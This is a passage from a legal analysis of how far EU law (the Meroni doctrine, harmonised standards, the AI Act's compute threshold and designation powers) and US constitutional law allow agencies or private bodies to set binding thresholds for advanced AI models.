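The last condition has caused most of the later argument. The Court reasoned that delegating a clearly defined power changes little, because the criteria largely determine the result whoever applies them. If the delegate has wide discretion, its choices replace the delegator's, and responsibility passes to the delegate. The High Authority could still refuse to approve the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court held that this was not enough to keep it responsible.

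The Court could have decided the case without this condition. Its Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges, thought the main problem was that companies had lost their legal protection. According to Patrin, the Advocate General would arguably have accepted the delegation if companies could have challenged the bodies' decisions.

### Institutional balance

The Court based its limit on discretion on the "balance of powers" in the Community's treaty, an idea that Patrin did not find in the parties' arguments. Lawyers now call this principle institutional balance. The treaties give each institution certain powers and specify how it is composed and who supervises it. A company that has to obey EU rules is entitled to have the important choices made by the institutions named in the treaties. If an institution gives broad discretion to an outside body, the company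 loses that guarantee, however competent the body is.

The principle serves some of the same purposes as the separation of powers in the United States. It fits the EU better, because EU institutions do not correspond neatly to a legislature and an executive. The Commission, for example, both proposes laws and carries them out.

In *Romano* (1981), the Court added a second limit. The dispute was over the exchange rate used to calculate a migrant worker's pension. An administrative commission on social security had set the rate, and the Court held that the Council could not empower such a body to adopt "acts having the force of law". The treaty then in force did not mention the commission or provide for court review of its acts, so the commission's decisions could guide national pension offices but not bind them. According to Simoncini's *Eroding Meroni* (2025), the two cases together left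 agencies with narrow executive tasks and no power to regulate.

The legislature went on creating agencies anyway, for subjects such as medicines, aviation and chemicals. Scholten and van Rijsbergen's *The Limits of Agencification in the European Union* counted at least 35 by 2014, up from ten in 2000, although no treaty article provides for creating them. It was unclear whether *Meroni*, a ruling about private bodies, applied to these public agencies. Chamon's *EU agencies* argued in 2010 that it did not carry over easily, partly because most agencies had received powers previously exercised by national authorities rather than by the Commission. Chamon also thought the Commission had a motive for reading *Meroni* strictly, since it did not want agencies to become rivals.

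### The short-selling case

In 2014 the Court ruled on an emergency power that lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban or restrict short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. The EU gave ESMA this power in 2012, after the financial crisis had led some governments to fear that short sellers were driving prices down and spreading panic. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?*, a paper on the case, stresses that ESMA's measures override those of national regulators.

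The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul this power. It argued that ESMA would have to make subjective market judgements with large consequences for economic policy, which *Meroni* did not allow. It added that a general ban on short selling would have the force of law, contrary to *Romano*.

In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Court upheld the power because the legislature had restricted it at every stage:

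- **Trigger:** ESMA may act only against a threat to the orderly functioning and integrity of financial markets, or to the stability of the financial system. The threat must cross borders, and national regulators must have failed to deal with it adequately.
- **Factors:** ESMA must consider whether its measure would significantly reduce the threat, whether traders could exploit differences between national rules, and whether the harm to markets would be out of proportion to the benefit.
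- **Consultation:** ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, and notify the national regulators concerned.
- **Duration:** ESMA must review each measure at least every three months, and a measure that it does not renew expires.

The Court also noted that ESMA, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, was a public body that the EU legislature had created. It rejected the argument from *Romano* because the treaties now let people challenge the acts of EU agencies in court, including acts of general application. The Court inferred from this that agencies may adopt such acts.

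### Did the Court relax Meroni or restate it?

The Court of Justice issues a single judgment with no dissents, so disagreement about this ruling has come from lawyers and scholars. Simoncini thinks the Court loosened the doctrine by allowing ESMA some discretion where the task needs a high degree of professional expertise, whereas the 1958 judgment seemed to confine delegates to executing a policy. Scholten and van Rijsbergen go further and describe the ruling as arguably a new delegation doctrine. They regret its leniency because the Court neither said how much power an agency may have nor gave the legislature a reason to settle the matter.

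Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) reads the case more narrowly. It observes that the Court, to uphold ESMA's power, had to stress how tightly the legislature had confined it. On this view, the old test still applies and ESMA's power met it. Two of the chambers' barristers had represented the United Kingdom, which lost the case, so the chambers had some interest in finding limits in the judgment.

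Each side is right about a different part of the doctrine. The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed *Romano* by allowing agencies to make general rules as well as decide individual cases, but it kept the ban on broad discretion. It confirmed both points in *Commission v SRB* (2024), explaining that what matters is whether an agency has broad discretion or precisely delineated executive powers, regardless of whether its acts are individual or general. Discretion is broad, in particular, when it covers the fundamental issues of a policy area, where someone has to reconcile objectives that may conflict.

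Many powers fall in between. ESMA must weigh a threat to markets against the harm a ban would do, which looks like reconciling objectives. The Court treated this as a permissible technical judgement because the legislature had already identified the threat and the factors to consider. Simoncini wants the Court to say openly that agencies may use discretion once the legislature has made the policy choices. She also wants it to stop contrasting political decisions with technical ones, because complex technical assessments may also require value judgements. The American dispute over ozone supports her second point.

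### Why agencies draft rules that the Commission adopts

The Treaty on the Functioning of the EU gives the EU legislature two main ways to have others make detailed binding rules. Neither names agencies among those who may make them.

| | Article 290: delegated acts | Article 291: implementing acts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law | Set uniform conditions for carrying out a law |
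| Author | The Commission | The Commission, or in special cases the Council |
| Control | Parliament or the Council may object to an act or revoke the power, as the law provides | Member states supervise the Commission, usually through committees |

The United Kingdom argued in the short-selling case that these were the only routes, so no agency could have a rule-making power of its own. The Court disagreed. It considered ESMA's power alongside the other rules on financial supervision and found that giving a specialised body a narrow power to respond to emergencies did not undermine the two articles.

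For ordinary rules, however, the legislature generally keeps to the treaty routes and uses agencies as drafters. ESMA and its counterparts for banking and insurance draft "technical standards", which the Commission adopts as delegated or implementing acts. Once adopted, these are binding EU law, unlike the standards that private bodies write. The legislature gets the agencies' expertise, and an institution named in the treaty takes legal responsibility.

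The Commission may reject or amend a draft, but it may not change the content without first coordinating with the agency. Simoncini calls the procedure "byzantine" and argues that it strongly limits how the Commission can use powers that the treaty gave to it alone. Chamon had raised the more general problem that the Commission often lacks the expertise to assess an agency's advice, so the real decision lies with the agency.

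Agencies also influence companies through non-binding guidelines. A regulator that departs from them may have to explain why, and the agency may publish its name. In 2021 the Court held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul one set of banking guidelines, but that a national court could ask the Court whether they were valid. A company may therefore have some protection against an agency's guidelines, but it must first have a case in a national court.

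### A bank sold overnight

On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank announced that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a plan to transfer the whole bank to its competitor Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later, according to Simoncini. Shareholders and creditors who had lost their investments sued, arguing that the agency had made the decision and the Commission had simply signed it.

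The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled in 2022 that investors could challenge the SRB's plan directly. The Commission appealed and won in *Commission v SRB*, where the Court of Justice held that the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it, so investors had to sue the Commission instead.

The Court reached this result by asking what *Meroni* required. Rescuing a bank involves a choice between several interests, including financial stability, national budgets and the claims of shareholders and creditors. These are policy questions that an agency may not settle alone. But the legislature had given the Commission and the Council much more than a veto:

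1. A Commission representative may attend the SRB's meetings and see all its documents.
2. Once the SRB has sent its plan, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary aspects.
3. During the first 12 hours, the Commission may propose that the Council object because the plan is not in the public interest, or that it rule on a significant change in how much of a common rescue fund the SRB may spend.
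4. If the Commission or the Council objects, the SRB normally has eight hours to change the plan as they require. An objection on public-interest grounds ends the rescue.

The Commission and the Council could therefore replace the agency's judgement with their own, and the Court thought this was enough to prevent a transfer of responsibility. It also refused to separate the plan's technical parts from its discretionary parts, because the two were "inextricably linked". By endorsing the plan, the Commission had adopted the SRB's reasons as its own and had to defend all of them in court.

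This explains convincingly who is legally responsible, but less convincingly who made the decision, given how little time the Commission took over a major bank. Simoncini cites Brito Bastos, who criticised the General Court's earlier rulings because nobody can tell whether the Commission used its own judgement if it may simply refer to the agency's reasons. The appeal judgment does not resolve this problem. Requiring the Commission to give its own reasons on the main policy choices would address it, though this would be hard to do within 24 hours.

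The Court applied the same approach in May 2025 to a case about Sberbank, a Russian bank whose European subsidiary the SRB had dealt with in 2022. It held that Sberbank could not challenge the SRB's plan, because the plan was only a preparatory act, or the Commission's endorsement, because the endorsement did not directly concern the bank.

### What an agency may still decide alone

In *ABLV Bank v SRB* (2025), the Court accepted that EU agencies can sometimes make binding decisions of their own, rejecting a reading of the Banco Popular ruling that would have excluded this. ABLV, a Latvian bank, lost the ability to make payments in dollars in February 2018, after the US Treasury proposed to designate it a money-laundering concern. The European Central Bank found that ABLV was failing. The SRB then decided, without needing anyone's endorsement, that a rescue was not necessary in the public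 interest.

ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to take a formal decision of this kind. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the judges distinguished a refusal from a rescue partly because a refusal involves less discretion. The SRB can rescue a bank only if it finds that the legal conditions are met, and it must then balance competing interests when it chooses the tools. It can refuse a rescue if it finds that any one of those conditions is not met, and the legislature had defined the conditions by objective criteria.

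The SRB's chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation that the agency could refuse a rescue without endorsement by other EU institutions. The ruling matters beyond banking because one of the conditions for a rescue is the public interest, which requires the SRB to judge whether the rescue is necessary and proportionate to aims such as protecting depositors and financial stability. An agency is evidently allowed to make such a judgement alone if the legislature has specified the objectives and the question is narrow.

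Agencies also set binding numerical limits. In 2022 the EU's energy agency, ACER, decided to cap the price of balancing energy, the electricity that keeps supply equal to demand at short notice. The cap on the European trading platforms was €15,000 per megawatt-hour for 48 months, down from a technical limit of about €99,999. Two suppliers, RWE and Uniper, appealed to the agency's own Board of Appeal, which rejected their appeals.

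In June 2025 the General Court agreed with the board. According to *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market* (Burelli, 2026), the court treated the cap as an act of general application, which companies must challenge directly in the General Court, so the two suppliers had gone to the wrong body. Burelli objects that, for some of an agency's most technical decisions, companies lose the board's full review of the technical merits and get only the judges' more limited review. The case did not concern *Meroni*, so it is only modest evidence that an agency may choose such a number.

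### How the test differs from American law

American courts require only private bodies to be subordinate to a government agency, and the Supreme Court accepts the agency's approval however readily the agency gives it. The Court of Justice applies *Meroni* to public agencies too, and it held in 1958 that a power to refuse approval was not enough to justify broad discretion. An American federal agency can make policy choices that an EU agency would have to leave to the Commission or the legislature, as long as the statute gives it an intelligible principle to follow. Courts in both systems would probably accept the role of the private company that projects costs for the American telephone subsidies, because it applies formulas set by others.

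### The AI board as an EU agency

Suppose the EU legislature turns the nine specialists into an EU agency and tells them to set the maximum score "requisite to protect the public from serious harm". They choose 70, and the score binds developers at once. The Court of Justice would probably annul this mandate, because the nine would be deciding how much danger Europeans should accept in return for useful AI models, which is the fundamental issue in such a law. Giving the Commission a veto over the score would not make the mandate lawful, because the High Authority had that much control in *Meroni*.

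The result could change if the legislature made that choice itself, for example by banning any model that would let an untrained person make a weapon capable of killing a thousand people. The agency would have to find the score at which models reach that level of danger, using a specified kind of test, consulting national regulators and publishing its evidence. If trials with volunteers showed that models reach it at a score of about 75, and the legislature had set the safety margin, choosing a limit of 70 would be close to the expert judgement that the Court accepted from ESMA.

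Even this version carries some legal risk. ESMA's measures last three months unless it renews them, and it may act only when national regulators have failed to. A permanent limit on a whole industry's products is a greater power, and the Court might want tighter criteria or a larger role for the Commission. It would be legally safer for the agency to set a temporary limit for newly discovered dangers, which would expire unless the Commission adopted it as a lasting rule.

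The safest course is for the agency to draft the score and the Commission to adopt it as a delegated act. The law would still have to settle the essential elements, probably including the ban itself and the kind of harm that justifies it. The Commission should be able to change the score, for example from 70 to 65, rather than only accept or refuse the draft, and should have to adopt it by an express decision. The preamble to the bank-resolution law, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's ABLV judgment (*Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)*, 2025, in Italian), suggests that a plan may take effect if nobody objects within 24 hours. But the Court called the Commission's endorsement essential, so an AI law that relied on the Commission's silence would be open to legal challenge.

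Once the Commission has adopted the limit of 70, the agency could apply it to particular models. Deciding whether a model scored 74 on the prescribed test is the kind of defined task that *Meroni* has always allowed. If the legislature also let the agency exempt models whose benefits outweighed their dangers, the agency would again be balancing competing interests, so the Commission would need to make that decision. A developer would then have to sue the Commission to challenge the limit of 70, but the agency to dispute the score of 74.

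## Technical standards and AI thresholds in EU law

The Meroni doctrine limits what EU agencies may decide, but private organisations write much of the technical detail in EU product law. The AI Act relies on these organisations to write the detail for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the legislature wrote a computing threshold into the Act and let the Commission change it.

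### How a private standard gains legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by what it calls the New Approach. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note, explains that legislation sets only the essential requirements for a product and leaves the technical detail to private standards bodies, made up of experts and business representatives. The main ones are CEN and, for electrical products, CENELEC. A harmonised standard comes about in five steps:

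1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that describes the standards it wants and sets a deadline.
2. A technical committee writes a draft, and the national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against its request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The reference gives the standard's number and title but not its contents.
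5. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, which covers companies' internal procedures for managing quality. It applies to every industry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The committee's draft went to CEN's members in October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

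### Whether a voluntary standard involves delegation

A company may ignore a harmonised standard and prove in another way that its product is lawful. Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* defines these standards as non-binding specifications. If nobody has to obey them, it is hard to say that the EU has delegated a power to make binding rules.

In practice, companies are less free to ignore the standard, because a company that follows it knows in advance what inspectors will accept, while one that does not must persuade them case by case. Simoncini describes a similar effect in aviation, where the industry treats an EU agency's detailed safety codes as binding although they lack the force of law.

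The delay in applying the AI Act is good evidence of how much companies depend on standards. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union then postponed the main duties for high-risk AI in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They gave the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. If the standards were optional in practice, their absence would hardly have justified the postponement. The private bodies' lateness therefore helped determine when companies must obey the Act, although the legislators chose the new dates.

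### The cracked floors in Dublin

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained the mineral pyrite, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a CEN standard, particularly on sulphur, and that Irish Asphalt had broken its contract. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret a text that a private body had written.

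In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard "forms part of EU law". A product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity and may therefore be sold in every member state. Governments may not add their own requirements, and the Court had ruled against Germany in 2014 for doing so. The standard had these legal effects even though a company could prove compliance by other means.

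The Court also emphasised how closely the Commission controlled the work. The Commission's request specified the types of product and the characteristics that the standard should cover. CEN had to submit any proposed additions for analysis, report on its progress and have the final draft checked.

Under the ruling, the standard governed market access and so did not bind Irish judges to a particular way of proving that Irish Asphalt had broken its contract. But van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) observed in *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* that the ruling unsettled the seemingly self-evident assumption that standards could never be part of EU law. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control over standards bodies.

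### Cigarettes, toys and access to the text

*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned a standard that companies had to follow. An EU directive limits the tar in cigarette smoke to 10 milligrams per cigarette and requires manufacturers to measure it by a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body. ISO's method uses a smoking machine that leaves the filter's tiny ventilation holes open. A smoker's fingers and lips partly cover these holes, so the smoker may inhale more tar than the machine measures. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to take cigarettes that exceeded the directive's limits in real use off the market.

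The Court of Justice held that the legislature could require ISO's method, and that the tobacco industry's part in writing it did not make the directive invalid. But a private standard that a law makes compulsory can bind the public in general only if the EU publishes its text in the Official Journal. The EU had not published this one, but companies that could obtain it through their national standards bodies still had to follow it.

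The legislature had set the limit at 10 milligrams, but the private method determined what counted as 10 milligrams. An AI law could likewise set a maximum score of 70 and require developers to use a private body's test. If the test missed abilities that ordinary users could find, a dangerous model might score 66 and go on sale.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, since standards bodies earn money from selling their texts. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, reasoning that a harmonised standard can define people's rights and duties and that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those commercial interests. It did not decide whether copyright protects standards.

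Access therefore still depends partly on asking the Commission. Retailers continue to sell the texts, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a PDF for purchase. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in the drafting process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November.

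### Do standards bodies fall under Meroni?

These rulings support an argument that *Meroni* applies to standards bodies. If a standard is part of EU law and can define rights and duties, the bodies that write it exercise public power. They are private, like the bodies that set the scrap levy, so the same limits should apply to them. Before the Court ruled in the Dublin case, Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards?*, had already discussed whether this delegation was lawful.

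The objection is stronger for standards on AI than for standards on crushed rock. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the remaining risk from a high-risk system to an acceptable level. A committee that defines "acceptable" makes a policy choice, and *Meroni* reserves such choices for the EU's institutions.

*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that the Court, in the Dublin ruling, called standards part of EU law only to establish its jurisdiction over questions from national courts. The 2024 decision has weakened this defence of the system, because the Court relied on the same idea in a dispute about access to documents, where no national court had referred a question.

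A better reply is that the Commission remains in control. In the Dublin case, the Court described the standard as a measure that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors, and that has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. The Court did not cite *Meroni*, but its description would help answer a *Meroni* challenge. Publishing the reference could count as an endorsement like the one the Commission gave the Banco Popular plan.

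The Commission can refuse a standard or restrict its legal effect, but only the standards body can rewrite it. In Meroni (1958), the Court held that a power to refuse did not justify giving a private body broad discretion. Whether a delegation to a standards body is lawful would therefore depend on how much discretion the Commission's request left to that body. A request as detailed as the one for crushed rock would probably be lawful, but a request for a standard on acceptable risk that gave no criteria might well not be. The Court has not ruled on this question.

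Suppose the EU banned any model that posed "an unacceptable risk of serious harm", and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard. If their committee set a maximum score of 70, authorities would have to presume that a model scoring 66 was lawful. A developer whose model scored 74 could still offer other evidence of safety, so the standard would not ban the model outright. But the committee would have decided how much risk is acceptable, and a court could annul the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference. The legislature could make annulment less likely by defining the harm in the legislation and asking the committee only for a way to measure it.

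### Who decides what under the AI Act

The AI Act divides technical decisions among several bodies, but the Commission makes the final decision in each case. The table reflects the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus, which the EU published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

| Decision | Who advises or drafts | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
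| Change the computing threshold | Experts from the member states | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
| Designate a model as a systemic risk | The scientific panel can send an alert | The Commission | The developer can ask for a reassessment or sue |
| Give a standard legal effect | CEN and CENELEC write it | The Commission | A member state or Parliament can object, and the Commission rules on the objection |
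| Adopt common specifications | The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society | The Commission, by implementing act | A committee of member states can block them |
| Judge whether a code of practice is adequate | Outside experts draft it, and a board of national representatives gives an opinion | The Commission | Developers can decline to sign it |

### The computing threshold

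Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as amended and reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception.

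A model that crosses this threshold remains legal, but its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The Commission can add stronger measures afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

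The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the power, but changes already in force would stand.

A developer could argue that the threshold is an essential part of the Act because it determines who must comply, and that Article 290 does not let the Commission amend essential parts. The Commission could reply, with good reason, that the legislature chose the essential concept, high impact capabilities, and that the number is only evidence that a model has them. A developer would have a better case if the Commission raised the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> mainly to save European companies money, because the Act lets the Commission respond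 to technical change but does not mention relieving industry of costs.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had urged one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which dated from 2023. The July amendments left the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

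### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Commission must consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act does not rank these criteria. The Commission may amend this list too, but that work had low priority in the February note.

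The scientific panel is the closest European equivalent to the board of nine. Its members are independent experts selected by the Commission, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel's alerts place no duty on the developer, so a model it warns about stays outside the stricter rules if the Commission does nothing.

### Standards, common specifications and the code of practice

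The AI Act provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. For high-risk systems, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission's power to write specifications weakens the Meroni objection to standards bodies, because the Commission does not depend on them entirely. But the Commission needs staff to write them. The July amendments referred to delays in common specifications as well as in standards.

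For now, developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice. The original Act let the Commission approve the code by an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union removed that power in 2026, explaining that the code has limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and developers can use an adequate code to help show they have met their duties.

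Outside experts could therefore draft the code without raising much of a Meroni problem, since a developer can refuse to sign it and show compliance in another way. Under the code, each developer defines the capability levels at which it would consider a risk unacceptable, and there is no common limit. The nearest thing in EU law to the score of 70 is thus a threshold that each company sets for itself, though the Commission can challenge that choice under the Act.

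In an open letter that Uuk describes, three non-governmental organisations complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has begun to question developers itself, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

### Why the AI Office avoids most Meroni problems

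The AI Office enforces much of the Act, and the 2026 amendments gave it wider powers over AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and over AI in very large online platforms. It can enter business premises, demand documents, make binding decisions and impose fines. *Meroni* would severely limit these powers if the office were a separate agency.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the AI Act treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. When the office fines a company, the Commission is acting as an institution named in the treaties, and it has not delegated the power to an outside body. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help, but they do not make the decision.

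Some high-risk systems under the office's supervision need an independent check before they go on sale. The amended Act requires the Commission to entrust these checks to notified bodies, which are testing organisations, often private, that act on its behalf. The Commission may withdraw the task at once if a body does it badly. *Meroni* permits such delegation if the criteria are precise. Without finished standards, however, a tester may have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate or what risk is acceptable, and its discretion could become too broad.

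Placing the office inside the Commission also has a political drawback. The office reports on both enforcement and innovation, and it serves commissioners who want European AI companies to succeed. A commissioner could delay a stricter threshold for commercial reasons even if every engineer in the office supported it.

### If an independent agency set the thresholds

An independent EU agency could lawfully take over some of this work. It could check whether a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because the legislature has fixed the criterion and a court can verify the calculation.

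An agency could not take over the power to change the threshold by delegated act, which Article 290 reserves for the Commission. The legislature could try to avoid this limit by leaving the number out of the Act and telling the agency to set one that reflects the state of the art. But that instruction would not settle whether to lower the threshold because algorithms have improved or raise it because more ordinary models exceed it. The agency would have to weigh missed dangers against unnecessary burdens, and the Court of Justice could well consider that discretion too broad.

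Designation would cause similar trouble. With seven unranked criteria, an agency could reach opposite conclusions about a model with modest test results but 50 million users. The legislature could narrow the task, for example by requiring designation whenever a model matched the median score of those already designated. The 2025 ruling on the Latvian bank suggests that an agency may make a judgement alone when the law defines the conditions objectively.

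The Commission would also have to keep the power to take a model off the market, or at least be able to replace the agency's judgement with its own. The agency could still draft thresholds and recommend designations. If the law required the agency to publish its advice before the Commission acted, the public would know when the Commission had rejected a stricter limit.

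## American proposals for an AI rule-setting body

Congress has not yet given any body the kind of power over AI models that the European Commission holds. The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how much work they would leave to private organisations.

### A FINRA for AI

One popular proposal is an AI body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory organisation. Supporters include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Developers would submit their most advanced models to the body, which would examine them before release and monitor them afterwards. Mark Thomas, another supporter, would make membership compulsory and have the industry fund the body. The body's rules would have the force of law for members, and it would enforce them itself. A government agency could direct or veto its actions, and a developer could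 appeal a penalty to that agency and then to a federal court.

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), thinks the Constitution rules this out because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. His commentary for WLF in August 2026 builds the case in five steps:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one President, who cannot do all the work alone.
2. The President's helpers must take office as the Appointments Clause requires, and the President must be able to dismiss them.
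3. Nobody outside this structure may exercise real executive authority.
4. FINRA exercises such authority, since it enforces federal law and works as the SEC's "sidekick".
5. The people who write FINRA's rules, examine firms and bring cases did not take office in the required way.

Morgan concludes that a FINRA for AI would have the same defect, because "the presidency can't be privatized".

*Slaughter* supports Morgan's account of the President's role. His claim that FINRA's staff need constitutional appointments is harder to defend. An officer holds a continuing position established by law, whereas FINRA's directors serve a private Delaware corporation. In 2010 the Supreme Court contrasted the securities industry's private self-regulatory organisations with a board that oversees accountants, which it described as created and appointed by the government. Judge Duncan rejected a similar claim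 about the Horseracing Authority because it was private.

A defender who wins that point must then show that FINRA is subordinate to the SEC. This is fairly easy for rule-writing, because the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. The defender can dispute Morgan's fourth step by arguing that public officials hold the final authority and FINRA only assists them. This argument is weaker for penalties that take effect before the SEC has reviewed them, as *Alpine* showed.

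Volokh's view of appointments gives Morgan some support. But the older appeals court decisions favour FINRA, and in *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court applied the subordination test to a private company without considering who had appointed its staff. Morgan's argument therefore works better as a prediction of where the Court might go than as a description of current law.

A new AI body could be more vulnerable to legal challenge than FINRA. If Congress created it by a special law and let the President appoint most of its directors to reassure the public, it would probably count as part of the government, and its directors would need valid appointments. If the industry chose the directors, the problem in *Carter Coal* would be severe. FINRA has thousands of member firms, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so three or four of them could control a rival's access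 to the market.

### Cato's alternative

The Cato Institute accepts that AI poses real risks and sees some appeal in the FINRA model, but it also sees a dilemma in how closely the government should supervise a private regulator. A loosely supervised regulator would exercise public power without enough accountability, while close supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

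Cato's evidence is the history of securities regulation. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, described the government as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. Gaps in self-regulation led Congress in 1975 to put more rules and disciplinary decisions under SEC approval or review. Cato concedes that some of the change was justified, and one industry's history can't prove that government control always grows this way. But horse racing has moved in the same direction much faster, with Congress giving the FTC power to rewrite the Authority's rules only two years after creating the scheme.

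Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in its subject. A body for cybersecurity risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would develop tests and audit developers. A federal agency would either order disclosure, impose penalties and suspend releases itself, or promptly review the private bodies' decisions to do so before they took effect. This would avoid most of the dispute between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, because no private body could punish anyone on its own.

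Cato would leave the capability thresholds to a single technical body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, because they need to be uniform. But setting binding thresholds also means deciding how much danger to accept, so Congress would have to give CAISI an intelligible principle, and whoever approved the thresholds would need a valid appointment.

Dividing supervision also creates a practical difficulty. A general-purpose model that scores 66 on a biology test and 74 on a cybersecurity test could pass one body's review and fail the other's. Congress would have to decide whether one rejection is enough to keep the model off the market. Cato recommends fixed deadlines for agency review and a designated federal court for appeals, so the developer would at least know where to appeal.

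### Private regulators that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed several private regulators instead of a single self-regulatory organisation. The government would decide what regulation should achieve and license private firms to pursue those goals. Each developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of these firms, which would compete to find better methods.

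Letting developers choose a regulator weakens the comparison with *Carter Coal*, since a developer could avoid one that its rivals controlled. The scheme would still be mandatory, because every developer must have a regulator. The delegation objection depends on how precisely the government defines the result it wants. If Congress banned models that would let an untrained person make a weapon capable of killing a thousand people, the private regulators would only have to work out how to identify such models. But if Congress asked for "acceptable safety", one regulator might allow a risk score of up to 70 and another up to 78. A developer whose model scored 74 would hire the second, and a private firm would have decided how much danger the public must accept. An agency would need to approve each regulator's limit to keep the firms subordinate.

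### Opting in for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposes a more voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by wrongful conduct, when customers misused their models.

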